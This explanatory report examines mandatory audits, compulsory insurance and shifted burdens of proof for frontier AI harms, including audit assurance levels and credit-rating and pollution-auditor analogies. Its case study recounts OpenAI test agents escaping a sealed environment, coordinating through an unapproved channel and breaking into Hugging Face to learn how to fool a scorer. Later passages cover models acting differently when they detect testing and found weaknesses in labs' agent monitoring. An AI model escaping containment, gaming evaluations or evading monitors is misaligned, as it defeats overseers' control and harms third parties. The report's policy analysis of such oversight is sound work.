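# Mandatory audits, compulsory insurance and shifted burdens of proof for uncertain AI harms

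## Why some AI harms are hard to prevent, prove and pay for

Mandatory audits, compulsory insurance and shifted burdens of proof are legal tools for governing firms whose products might do serious harm that outsiders can neither foresee nor easily trace. Mandatory audits require a firm to open its systems and records to an outside examiner. Compulsory insurance requires it to arrange in advance for someone to pay its victims. If the burden of proof is shifted, a court may decide a disputed fact against the firm unless the firm produces evidence to the contrary. Governments have applied versions of these tools to older industries, including finance, nuclear power and chemicals. The current debate concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

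### Odds nobody knows and facts outsiders cannot see

A motor insurer can predict fairly closely how many of its customers will crash next year, though not which ones, because it has records on many past drivers. This is risk with known odds. When no such records exist and nobody can defend a particular number, economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who drew the distinction in 1921. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, puts AI in this second category because people do not yet know all the ways AI systems could do harm, let alone how likely or severe each would be.

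Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause an extinction-level event, and there are no past cases to show whose estimates are more accurate. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. The median respondent put the chance at 5 percent, and a tenth put it at 25 percent or higher. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, puts it above 50 percent.

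Many AI risks are more ordinary than this. When a chatbot's false answer costs a customer money, the victim and the size of the loss are easy to identify. Tran notes that major insurers are already piloting policies for such errors.

A developer may also understand a danger well when outsiders do not, because it has the test results, the logs of past incidents and the engineers who can interpret them. To a regulator without that access, the danger looks the same as Knightian uncertainty. The difference matters for policy because disclosure fixes the problem when the developer knows the odds, but does little when the developer does not know them either. In practice the two problems are mixed, because a developer usually knows much more than the public but not enough to be confident.

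### Rules beforehand, lawsuits afterwards

One way governments ordinarily control dangerous activities is to set rules in advance, such as requiring a licence, a test or a safety guard. Such rules work well when officials know which precautions help and the technology changes slowly enough for the rules to keep up. Friedman argues that frontier AI meets neither condition, because developers have more expertise and money than their regulators and rule-making is slow. His example is a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a fixed size, which would miss smaller models once engineers find ways to build dangerous capabilities into them. Developers could instead write and enforce their own rules, and to a large extent they have. But as O'Shaughnessy (2023) explains in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, the same company then supplies the information,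 judges it and decides what to do about it, and no outside body can force a change.

The other control is the lawsuit. Someone who suffers harm can sue for damages, which is money to make good the loss, and the prospect of paying gives firms a reason to take care beforehand. Under negligence, the claimant must show that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have. Under strict liability, the firm pays even if it was careful, though in a product case the claimant normally has to prove a defect. Under either standard, the claimant must also prove causation, which means, roughly, that the harm would not have happened without the firm's conduct or product. The burden of proof, the duty to establish a disputed fact, usually lies with the claimant, and the side that bears it loses on any point where the evidence is evenly balanced. PPC Land (2026) reported that Florida's attorney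 general pleaded both negligence and strict liability, along with several other claims, when suing OpenAI in June 2026 over its chatbot ChatGPT.

A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. Its victims are then not fully compensated, and the firm has little financial reason to prevent the part of the harm that it would never pay for. Friedman doubts that any AI company could pay for a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He thinks competition makes the problem worse, since a developer that moves computing power and staff from new capabilities to safety may lose ground to rivals that do not.

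Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. People usually raise it as an objection to insurance, since a driver with full cover parks less carefully. Friedman points out that judgment-proofness, a firm's inability to pay for all the harm it causes, is also a form of moral hazard. The firm takes more risk than it should because the public, without having agreed to, bears the losses the firm can't pay for. So the objection to insurance has some force, but moral hazard also exists without insurance.

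These weaknesses leave three gaps, and each of the tools answers mainly to one of them:

- Outsiders cannot see the risk. Regulators write rules without knowing what they are regulating, and customers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one. Audits address this gap.
- The firm cannot pay for the harm. Compulsory insurance, with shared pools behind it for the largest losses, addresses this one.
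- The victim cannot prove the case. The evidence of what a model did, and of what its developer knew, sits on the developer's computers. Changes to the burden of proof address this.

Closing one gap does not close the others, so a developer that can easily pay damages may still win in court because the claimant cannot show what went wrong. Tran describes this disadvantage as systematic, with claimants struggling to show carelessness, a defect or causation because AI systems are opaque and change, and because several firms may have helped build and run the system that caused the harm.

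### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models ran as agents, programs that work through many steps of a task on their own, in an environment that was meant to be sealed off from the internet. They got out, and although no person had told them to, hundreds of the agents took part over several days in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

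Hugging Face was the main victim. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company found that the intruder had reached a limited set of its internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other people download. Its staff had more than 17,000 logged attack events to analyse. Agents also took over an application run by a customer of Modal, another AI cloud company. The harm was small compared with Friedman's catastrophes, and OpenAI could presumably pay for it. The case is useful because it shows how little anyone outside OpenAI could have found out alone.

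Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The rest of the chronology comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A security alert inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

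OpenAI's records also contained earlier signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through an unapproved channel and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident and made repairs, and cyberattack testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message channel or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated these missed signals as the main news in OpenAI's technical report, where the company conceded that, with hindsight, some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

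A negligence case is mostly about what the firm knew and when. Here the public has a fair idea of the answer because OpenAI chose to publish one. The case is also less simple than one where a developer understands a risk and hides it from outsiders, because some of OpenAI's staff had seen the separate pieces of information, but the people who needed them had not put them together.

OpenAI let outsiders investigate, on terms that it set. It invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Three people worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in all, with about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and how they reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that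 roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, communicated with each other, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. METR also found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it. Early accounts had said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR found that they could already generate answers.

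METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did, although METR had to hand much of the reading to AI systems that it called often unreliable. It offers almost no evidence of whether OpenAI had been careful, because the agreed terms excluded that subject. The investigators were not to assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the planned fixes would work. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, though OpenAI supplied further data when they asked. OpenAI could also strike non-public information from the text; METR stated that, apart from cuts marked in the report, nothing important to the conclusions had been removed. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators also wrote that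 they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets a government act against conduct that endangers the community. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give the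 details, answering subpoenas (legal orders to hand over evidence) with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but in its own published chronology the company credits its internal alert of 19 July.

These are allegations. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since. But if Bonta is even partly right about the subpoenas, a state government with legal power to demand documents still lacks important facts four months after the attack, and a private claimant could expect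 to learn even less. A public interest law nonprofit has brought its own case over the attack, alleging that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*).

California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct at issue. It is not asking for damages for Hugging Face.

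### Harms with no clear victim or cause

Announcing the suit in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta's office argued that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. That cost is a real harm. If hospitals, banks and small firms all spend a little more on computer security because AI agents sometimes escape control, the total could easily exceed what Hugging Face lost. But no single hospital could say which developer it was defending against, or how much of its security spending was due to AI.

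Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long a response takes, an approach borrowed from the scholar Louis Pauly. Private insurance works best for simple risks with clear victims and measurable losses. Harms that are complex, slow and spread across whole populations are at the opposite extreme, and environmental degradation is the standard example. Tran expects AI to cause some harms of this kind, including gradual damage to culture, the environment and the information people rely on.

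Mandatory audits, compulsory insurance and shifted burdens of proof all work poorly for harms that many AI systems cause together. An auditor examines one company against a standard, and every company might pass while their combined output still makes it harder for people to know which pictures and documents to trust. An insurer pays a claim, which requires a claimant, a loss and usually a date. A court can presume that a developer's system caused an injury until the developer proves otherwise, but when thousands of systems each contributed a little, applying that presumption to one developer would be arbitrary. Public nuisance law goes somewhat further, because the state can sue on everyone's behalf without finding individual victims, but the state still needs a defendant whose conduct it can single out. General regulation or taxation would probably work better for much of this class of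 harm.

Harm that crosses borders raises similar problems, even when it is clear who the victim is. Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which country's law should apply. In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model, and the chatbot gives patients wrong information. The patients may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes them anything.

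Insurance and court judgments compensate people after a harm, but the most extreme harm, an extinction-level event of the kind in Friedman's survey, would leave nobody to compensate. Mandatory audits, compulsory insurance and shifted burdens of proof can help against that danger only by changing what developers do beforehand.

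## What an audit of an AI developer examines

In a third-party audit, an outside body with access to non-public information examines a developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. METR's visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in met only part of this definition, because METR saw private material but did not measure OpenAI against a standard. Most outside work on AI models so far has also lacked at least one part of the definition.

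*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an audit from two activities that go into it. Evaluation means measuring the properties of a system or an organisation, for example by setting a model a thousand virology questions and counting the correct answers. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An auditor does both systematically, then judges whether the developer's statements are accurate or its practices meet the standard.

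Certification is a formal declaration that a product or organisation meets a standard. It is usually based on a test or an audit, though an audit may instead produce a list of faults. A regulator's inspection can examine the same things as an audit, but an inspector works for the state and can demand documents and punish violations, while an auditor sees only what a contract or statute allows. A certificate is only as reliable as the examination behind it. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues report that the American aviation regulator had by then delegated so much of its work that Boeing itself certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts.

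In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR asked people not to say it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, which it had tested in informal pilots. Its testers never had the final version of GPT-4, and they had not yet tried fine-tuning, which is further training to bring out particular abilities.

### One model or the whole company

The simplest thing to audit is a single model, which an outsider can test through much the same interface that customers use. A security audit checks whether an intruder or a dishonest employee could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or tamper with its training. An audit of internal use covers what the company's own staff and agents do with models that may never go on sale. An audit of decision-making examines who can delay a release, what evidence they see and how often managers overrule them. Most leading developers also publish a safety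 framework, which sets out the dangers they will test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. An auditor can check whether the company followed it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* also includes the design of training among the things to audit, which covers the data, the computing power and the planned experiments.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the main object, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

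- The auditor examines the flagship model, while a custom version for one customer, or an internal tool with wider permissions, carries more risk.
- The model stays the same, but the company changes the software around it, for example by relaxing a filter.
- Parts that are safe alone are unsafe together. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but contribute to the same harm when it works as an agent through a long chain of steps.
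- The company guards its public product well and its stored weights badly, so that a thief gets the model without any of the filters.

The closest thing yet to a company-wide audit is the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. METR also said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, partly because any company could have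 dropped out silently.

METR has also tested internal safeguards more directly. Its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents, and three weeks working with a Redwood Research employee to attack OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities both times.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. The auditing proposal has several co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which are obvious candidates to carry out such audits. The proposal therefore comes from people with a stake in auditing, though they include many of the people with practical experience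 of anything close to it.

In the proposal, frontier AI auditing means that outsiders with "deep, secure access to non-public information" verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The proposal covers developers whose systems are within a year of the state of the art, and it deals mainly with models whose weights stay private. It addresses four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, information security failures, and harms from people's interaction with AI, such as emotional dependence. It leaves out slow, society-wide effects such as the loss of skills.

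Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to much more than the model. Depending on the audit, this could include versions of the model with the safeguards removed, records of how the company used its computing power, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, auditors could work on company premises or on monitored devices, or divide the material so that no one person sees it all. Software can also let an auditor run tests while each side's data stays hidden from the other, but when they wrote, it had worked only on small, non-production systems. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count that against the company, as financial auditors do.

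An assurance level is a grade for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, given the audit's access, depth and duration. The proposal has four, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Its cost estimates are, by its own account, very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through its interface, with filters on and off; its written reasoning; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled coaxing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
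| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some internal workings of key systems; samples of logs; incident records; staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything about all models, including weights and training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware |
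| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records across all hardware; facilities, at short notice; several independent teams share the work | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and selective disclosure | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice. They counted among its first examples METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read internal materials, sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 in early to mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in early and late 2027 respectively, if serious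 investment began soon.

METR's four-company pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It had AAL-2's company-wide view, but it relied heavily on what the companies chose to share about how they used and monitored AI. Anthropic has since agreed to give six METR staff access much like that of its employees (Irwin, 2026, *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*), which resembles the standing presence AAL-3 would need.

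### One claim, checked at each level

Suppose a developer states, "Our safeguards block requests for help with biological weapons." An auditor would first have to make the claim precise enough to test, by establishing whether it covers every version of the model or only the public chatbot, what counts as help, and whether "block" means always or 99 times in 100.

At AAL-1, a small team would have a few weeks to write its own requests, some plain and some disguised, and send them to the model with the filters on and then off. Comparing the results shows whether the model has dangerous knowledge and how much of the protection comes from the filters. If requests get through easily, the claim is false, and the team has found this out with little effort. If they don't, the team can report that a few weeks of fairly ordinary attacks failed. It would still be relying on the company's statement that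 customers use the same system with the same settings.

An AAL-2 team would have months to work and bring in biosecurity specialists. It could repeat some of the company's own tests, check statistically that the model it examined matches the one on sale, and read the records of the decision to release it. It might learn that the company had published only its best test results, or that managers had approved the release before the filters passed testing. It could still miss an unfiltered version built for one research customer if that version fell outside the team's sample.

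That version would be hard to hide from an AAL-3 auditor, who may inspect any system and whose monitoring flags changes as they happen. If an engineer loosened a filter because biology students kept complaining, the certification would lapse or drop a grade until the auditor had looked again. To get away with a false claim at this level, the company would have to feed false data to the monitoring.

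AAL-4 deals with a company that would do that. Signed records from the computer chips would reveal even a small copy of the model running without safeguards, and several independent teams would make unannounced visits. Brundage and colleagues considered this infeasible in January 2026, but they think governments may eventually need it, for instance to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

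Higher assurance levels mostly settle doubts about whether the company is honest and whether the auditor has seen everything that matters. They do less to settle whether an untried phrasing would get past the filters. Auditors at these levels have more time, more specialists and access to the model's internals, which helps, but even an AAL-4 auditor could only report that strong attacks had failed.

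### The argument for audits

The case for audits rests on four premises:

1. Developers hold private information that is decisive for judging how dangerous their systems are.
2. They cannot publish all of it.
3. Outsiders with confidential access can judge it.
4. Regulators, customers, insurers and others will act on the verdict.

All four have to hold. For example, if developers could safely publish everything, a law requiring publication would be simpler than one requiring audits.

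The Hugging Face case is strong evidence that developers hold decisive private information, since almost everything the public knows about the cause came from OpenAI's own records. Developers may also keep their most capable models in-house, where outside users cannot test them. The premise is weaker for dangers that the developer does not understand either, because its files will not explain them. But auditors can also find problems that the developer missed. Presumably, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew about the vulnerabilities that METR found in their monitoring.

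Some information should stay private. Details of how a filter works help people get around it, and logs contain customers' data. Companies can overuse this excuse, though, and Brundage and colleagues agree that developers could publish more than they do. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns part of an Anthropic risk report, METR saw a version containing only five passages that the public one lacked. This is limited evidence that a developer can publish most of its written reasoning, though not necessarily the records behind it. An auditor can also tell the public whether the missing parts are important. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions against four criteria.

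There is less evidence that others will act on the verdict. Brundage and colleagues expect business customers to prefer audited models and insurers to offer them better terms, as has happened with other products. They acknowledge that market pressure has limits, since some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, do not put business customers first, and others may see a short-term advantage in doing less careful work. If only careful companies volunteer, they bear the cost while the riskiest developers go unexamined, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory. People may also rely too heavily on a verdict. In finance, the public tends to believe that a clean audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although auditors promise much less.

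The hardest premise to defend is that outsiders can judge what they see. Before several model releases, government testers in Britain and the United States did find safety problems, which the developers then fixed. But critics question the tests and doubt that there are enough people to run them.

### Limits of the tests

A test reveals only the behaviour that testers manage to draw out of a model, which may be capable of much worse. Brundage and colleagues describe conditions that make testing harder, such as having only a few weeks or even days, tight limits on the number of queries, and models that change during the test. It would help to give evaluators more time, the right to fine-tune the model, and access to versions trained to comply with any request. Even so, audits are better at finding dangers than at proving safety. Similarly, a company that hires people to break into its computer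 network learns much more if they succeed than if they fail, but it still finds the exercise worth paying for. It would be a mistake for a law to treat a clean audit as proof that a model is safe.

The model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran clean only during emissions tests. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but that the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so the change in behaviour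 is harder to spot.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, replied that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Both seem right, because records of real use are harder for a model to game than a staged test but do not show dangers that have not yet occurred. Only a company-level audit gives access to these records. Steinhardt said the field does not really know how to solve the problem of finding new dangers in advance.

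### Immature standards and too few auditors

In September 2026, Krywko found that no standard existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves. The American standards agency NIST was still taking comments on a draft framework for evaluating AI systems until 6 October, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry body to test advanced models before release. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals of an audit fixed and let the methods change with the technology. A nonprofit body would inspect the auditors' work, using standards approved by the government. Flexible methods would suit the technology better than a fixed checklist, which companies could learn to satisfy without becoming safer. They would also leave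 a lot to the auditor's judgment, so two competent auditors might reach different verdicts on the same company.

Good auditors are also scarce. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that very few people can answer both the technical questions and the related ones about company governance. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. He also thinks the team needs to talk to people, because having a million documents is no more useful to an auditor than having none.

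Even so, demand for audits is growing quickly. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Money seems to be the smaller obstacle. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. At Brundage and colleagues' rough prices, that would pay for dozens of AAL-2 audits, though METR has other plans for much of it.

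Brundage and colleagues answer that laboratories for testing consumer products multiplied once there was enough demand, and that AI auditors could bring in academics, accounting firms and security specialists. Such growth is plausible over several years, but deadlines a few weeks or months away would probably lead to shallow audits or leave most of the work to the same few organisations. Automation could help existing auditors do more, but METR described the AI systems it used to read transcripts in its work at OpenAI as often unreliable.

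Even a competent audit may prove little if it measures the developer only against its own promises. A company that promises only to think about safety before each release will pass easily. Irwin describes the audit duty that Illinois enacted in July 2026 as fairly light because it holds firms to their own commitments. Such an audit can still catch a company that breaks its word, and customers and investors can compare what companies promise. But it also gives developers a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is easier to comply with than a demanding one. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors apply the industry's best practices as well as the company's own commitments. Until those practices are specific enough that a company could clearly fail to meet them, whether a developer passes will depend heavily on how much it chose to promise.

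## Who should choose and pay the auditor

Even a demanding standard does little good if the auditor has a reason to apply it gently. Independence means freedom from such reasons, and an auditor can have some of it without having all of it. Five questions show how much:

- Who selects the auditor? A developer that makes the choice can choose someone lenient.
- Who pays? An auditor that lives on a client's fees puts its income at risk by failing the client.
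- Who can dismiss the auditor? A developer that can end the work, or withdraw access halfway through, has a hold over the auditor even if it never uses that power.
- Who controls publication? If the developer can cut or delay the findings, outsiders may never learn the worst of them.
- Who suffers if the auditor is wrong? An auditor that clears a dangerous system may lose its good name, but the people the system harms usually lose much more.

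OpenAI did not pay METR for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but it had a say in who investigated, what the investigation covered and what was published. A government inspectorate would be more independent on most of these points, because the company neither picks nor employs the inspector. But governments have few people who understand frontier models, and the best-known proposals for private auditors start from this shortage.

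### The case for competing licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose "regulatory markets". They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, while self-regulation leaves companies answerable to nobody. Under their proposal, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, then license and oversee private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would work out the technical detail. Because the regulators would compete for customers, they would have a commercial reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems.

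Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has proposed a voluntary version called "private governance". A developer could join a government-authorised private body, which would confirm that the developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would get some protection from lawsuits. Government could authorise any number of these bodies, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking compliance. The scheme would also compete with ordinary law, since developers that found it worse could stay out.

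The nonprofit Fathom has turned these ideas into model legislation, under which government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to audit or certify AI developers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, also worries that detailed rules would fall behind the technology. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, because it sets one public standard, that developers adequately mitigate catastrophic risk, and lets licensed verifiers improve their own methods of testing whether developers meet it. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies, so it has no obvious financial stake in making verification easy.

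IVOs could help with two weaknesses of current audits. First, auditing a company against its own promises rewards vague promises. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom's team compares the IVO's job to a crash test, which measures a car's safety whatever its maker has promised. Second, there are too few auditors. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act matters mainly because it would create a market for verification, which would become a field of its own and attract engineers. Both arguments are plausible, but neither depends on letting the developer choose its verifier, which most current proposals allow.

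### Shopping for a lenient verifier

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects to this feature. He reasons that an IVO needs repeat business from the developers it clears, so it has a strong incentive to grade leniently, and a developer that can shop among IVOs will find the most lenient one. On this account, the competition that was supposed to improve the verifiers makes them worse, because the developers they compete for don't want strictness.

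Defenders of the model often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products although manufacturers pay for its tests. Weil replies that UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned, and that it earned its authority while it was accountable to them. Weil adds that UL's present arrangement works because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might electrocute, so they want a reliable mark. Much of the danger from frontier AI falls on people who never bought anything from the developer, as it did on Hugging Face, and customers have little reason to insist on a strict verifier to protect them.

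Credit ratings are the standard example of what can go wrong when the firm being assessed pays the assessor. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and the firms that issue the bonds pay the big agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, these agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to large numbers of securities built out of risky loans. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt cut into safer and riskier slices. They found that one leading agency often approved a larger AAA slice than its own model implied, and that it made the largest increases where the model implied the smallest slices. Of the AAA-rated deals issued before April 2007, 91.2 percent met only the agency's standard for AA, the next grade down. The deals with the largest adjustments later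 suffered the worst downgrades.

These figures show that the ratings were too high, but they do not prove that the fees were the reason, because an agency could have overrated bonds through poor judgment rather than corruption. Better evidence comes from the 1970s, when Moody's already charged issuers but Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's ratings were higher until Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, after which Standard & Poor's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) supports Weil's claim about competition. It found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted default less well.

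### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

Supporters of IVOs usually reply that government can revoke the licence of any verifier that grades too easily. Weil answers that somebody in government would then have to recognise easy grading, which takes enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful firms. If government could build a body with both, he argues, much of the reason for handing the work to private verifiers would disappear.

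Weil is right that the scheme needs public expertise, but how much depends on the kind of harm. For common harms, an agency could compare the number of incidents among each verifier's clients. If one verifier's clients had twice as many serious incidents as another's, the agency could demand an explanation without knowing much about how the models work. Fathom seems to have a similar check in mind when it describes revoking a licence because a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

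The agency can't judge verifiers by counting catastrophes, which are what the FRONTIER Act covers, because a careless verifier could have a perfect record for years before the first one. To catch careless verifiers sooner, the agency would have to repeat some of their audits. This takes experts, though fewer than writing all the rules and inspecting every developer would. The British and American governments already employ some people who test models before release. The reply to Weil therefore holds only if the government pays for a small, capable team of its own. His objection would fully apply to a law that created IVOs to avoid hiring such people.

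A regulator will also hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence when only a few firms hold one, because the firm's clients would struggle to find another auditor. Connecticut's new pilot scheme allows at most five IVOs. In 2006 the US Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to revoke a rating agency's registration, but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings. The power came too late to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, but none of the three largest agencies has lost its registration since, and they still dominate the market.

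### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

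The researchers and the regulator ran the trial for two years with 473 factories. They left 240 under the old rules and changed several things at once for the other 233, which were chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other technicians to repeat the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year they also paid auditors a bonus for accuracy.

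Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' reported readings fell suspiciously just under the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The factories they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it had accurate readings.

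This is strong evidence because the factories under the new rules were chosen at random. It shows that auditors lie less when the client does not choose or pay them and someone checks their work, and that honest reports can change what firms do. It does not show how much each rule contributed, so a government that assigned auditors at random but left out the repeat measurements might see much less improvement.

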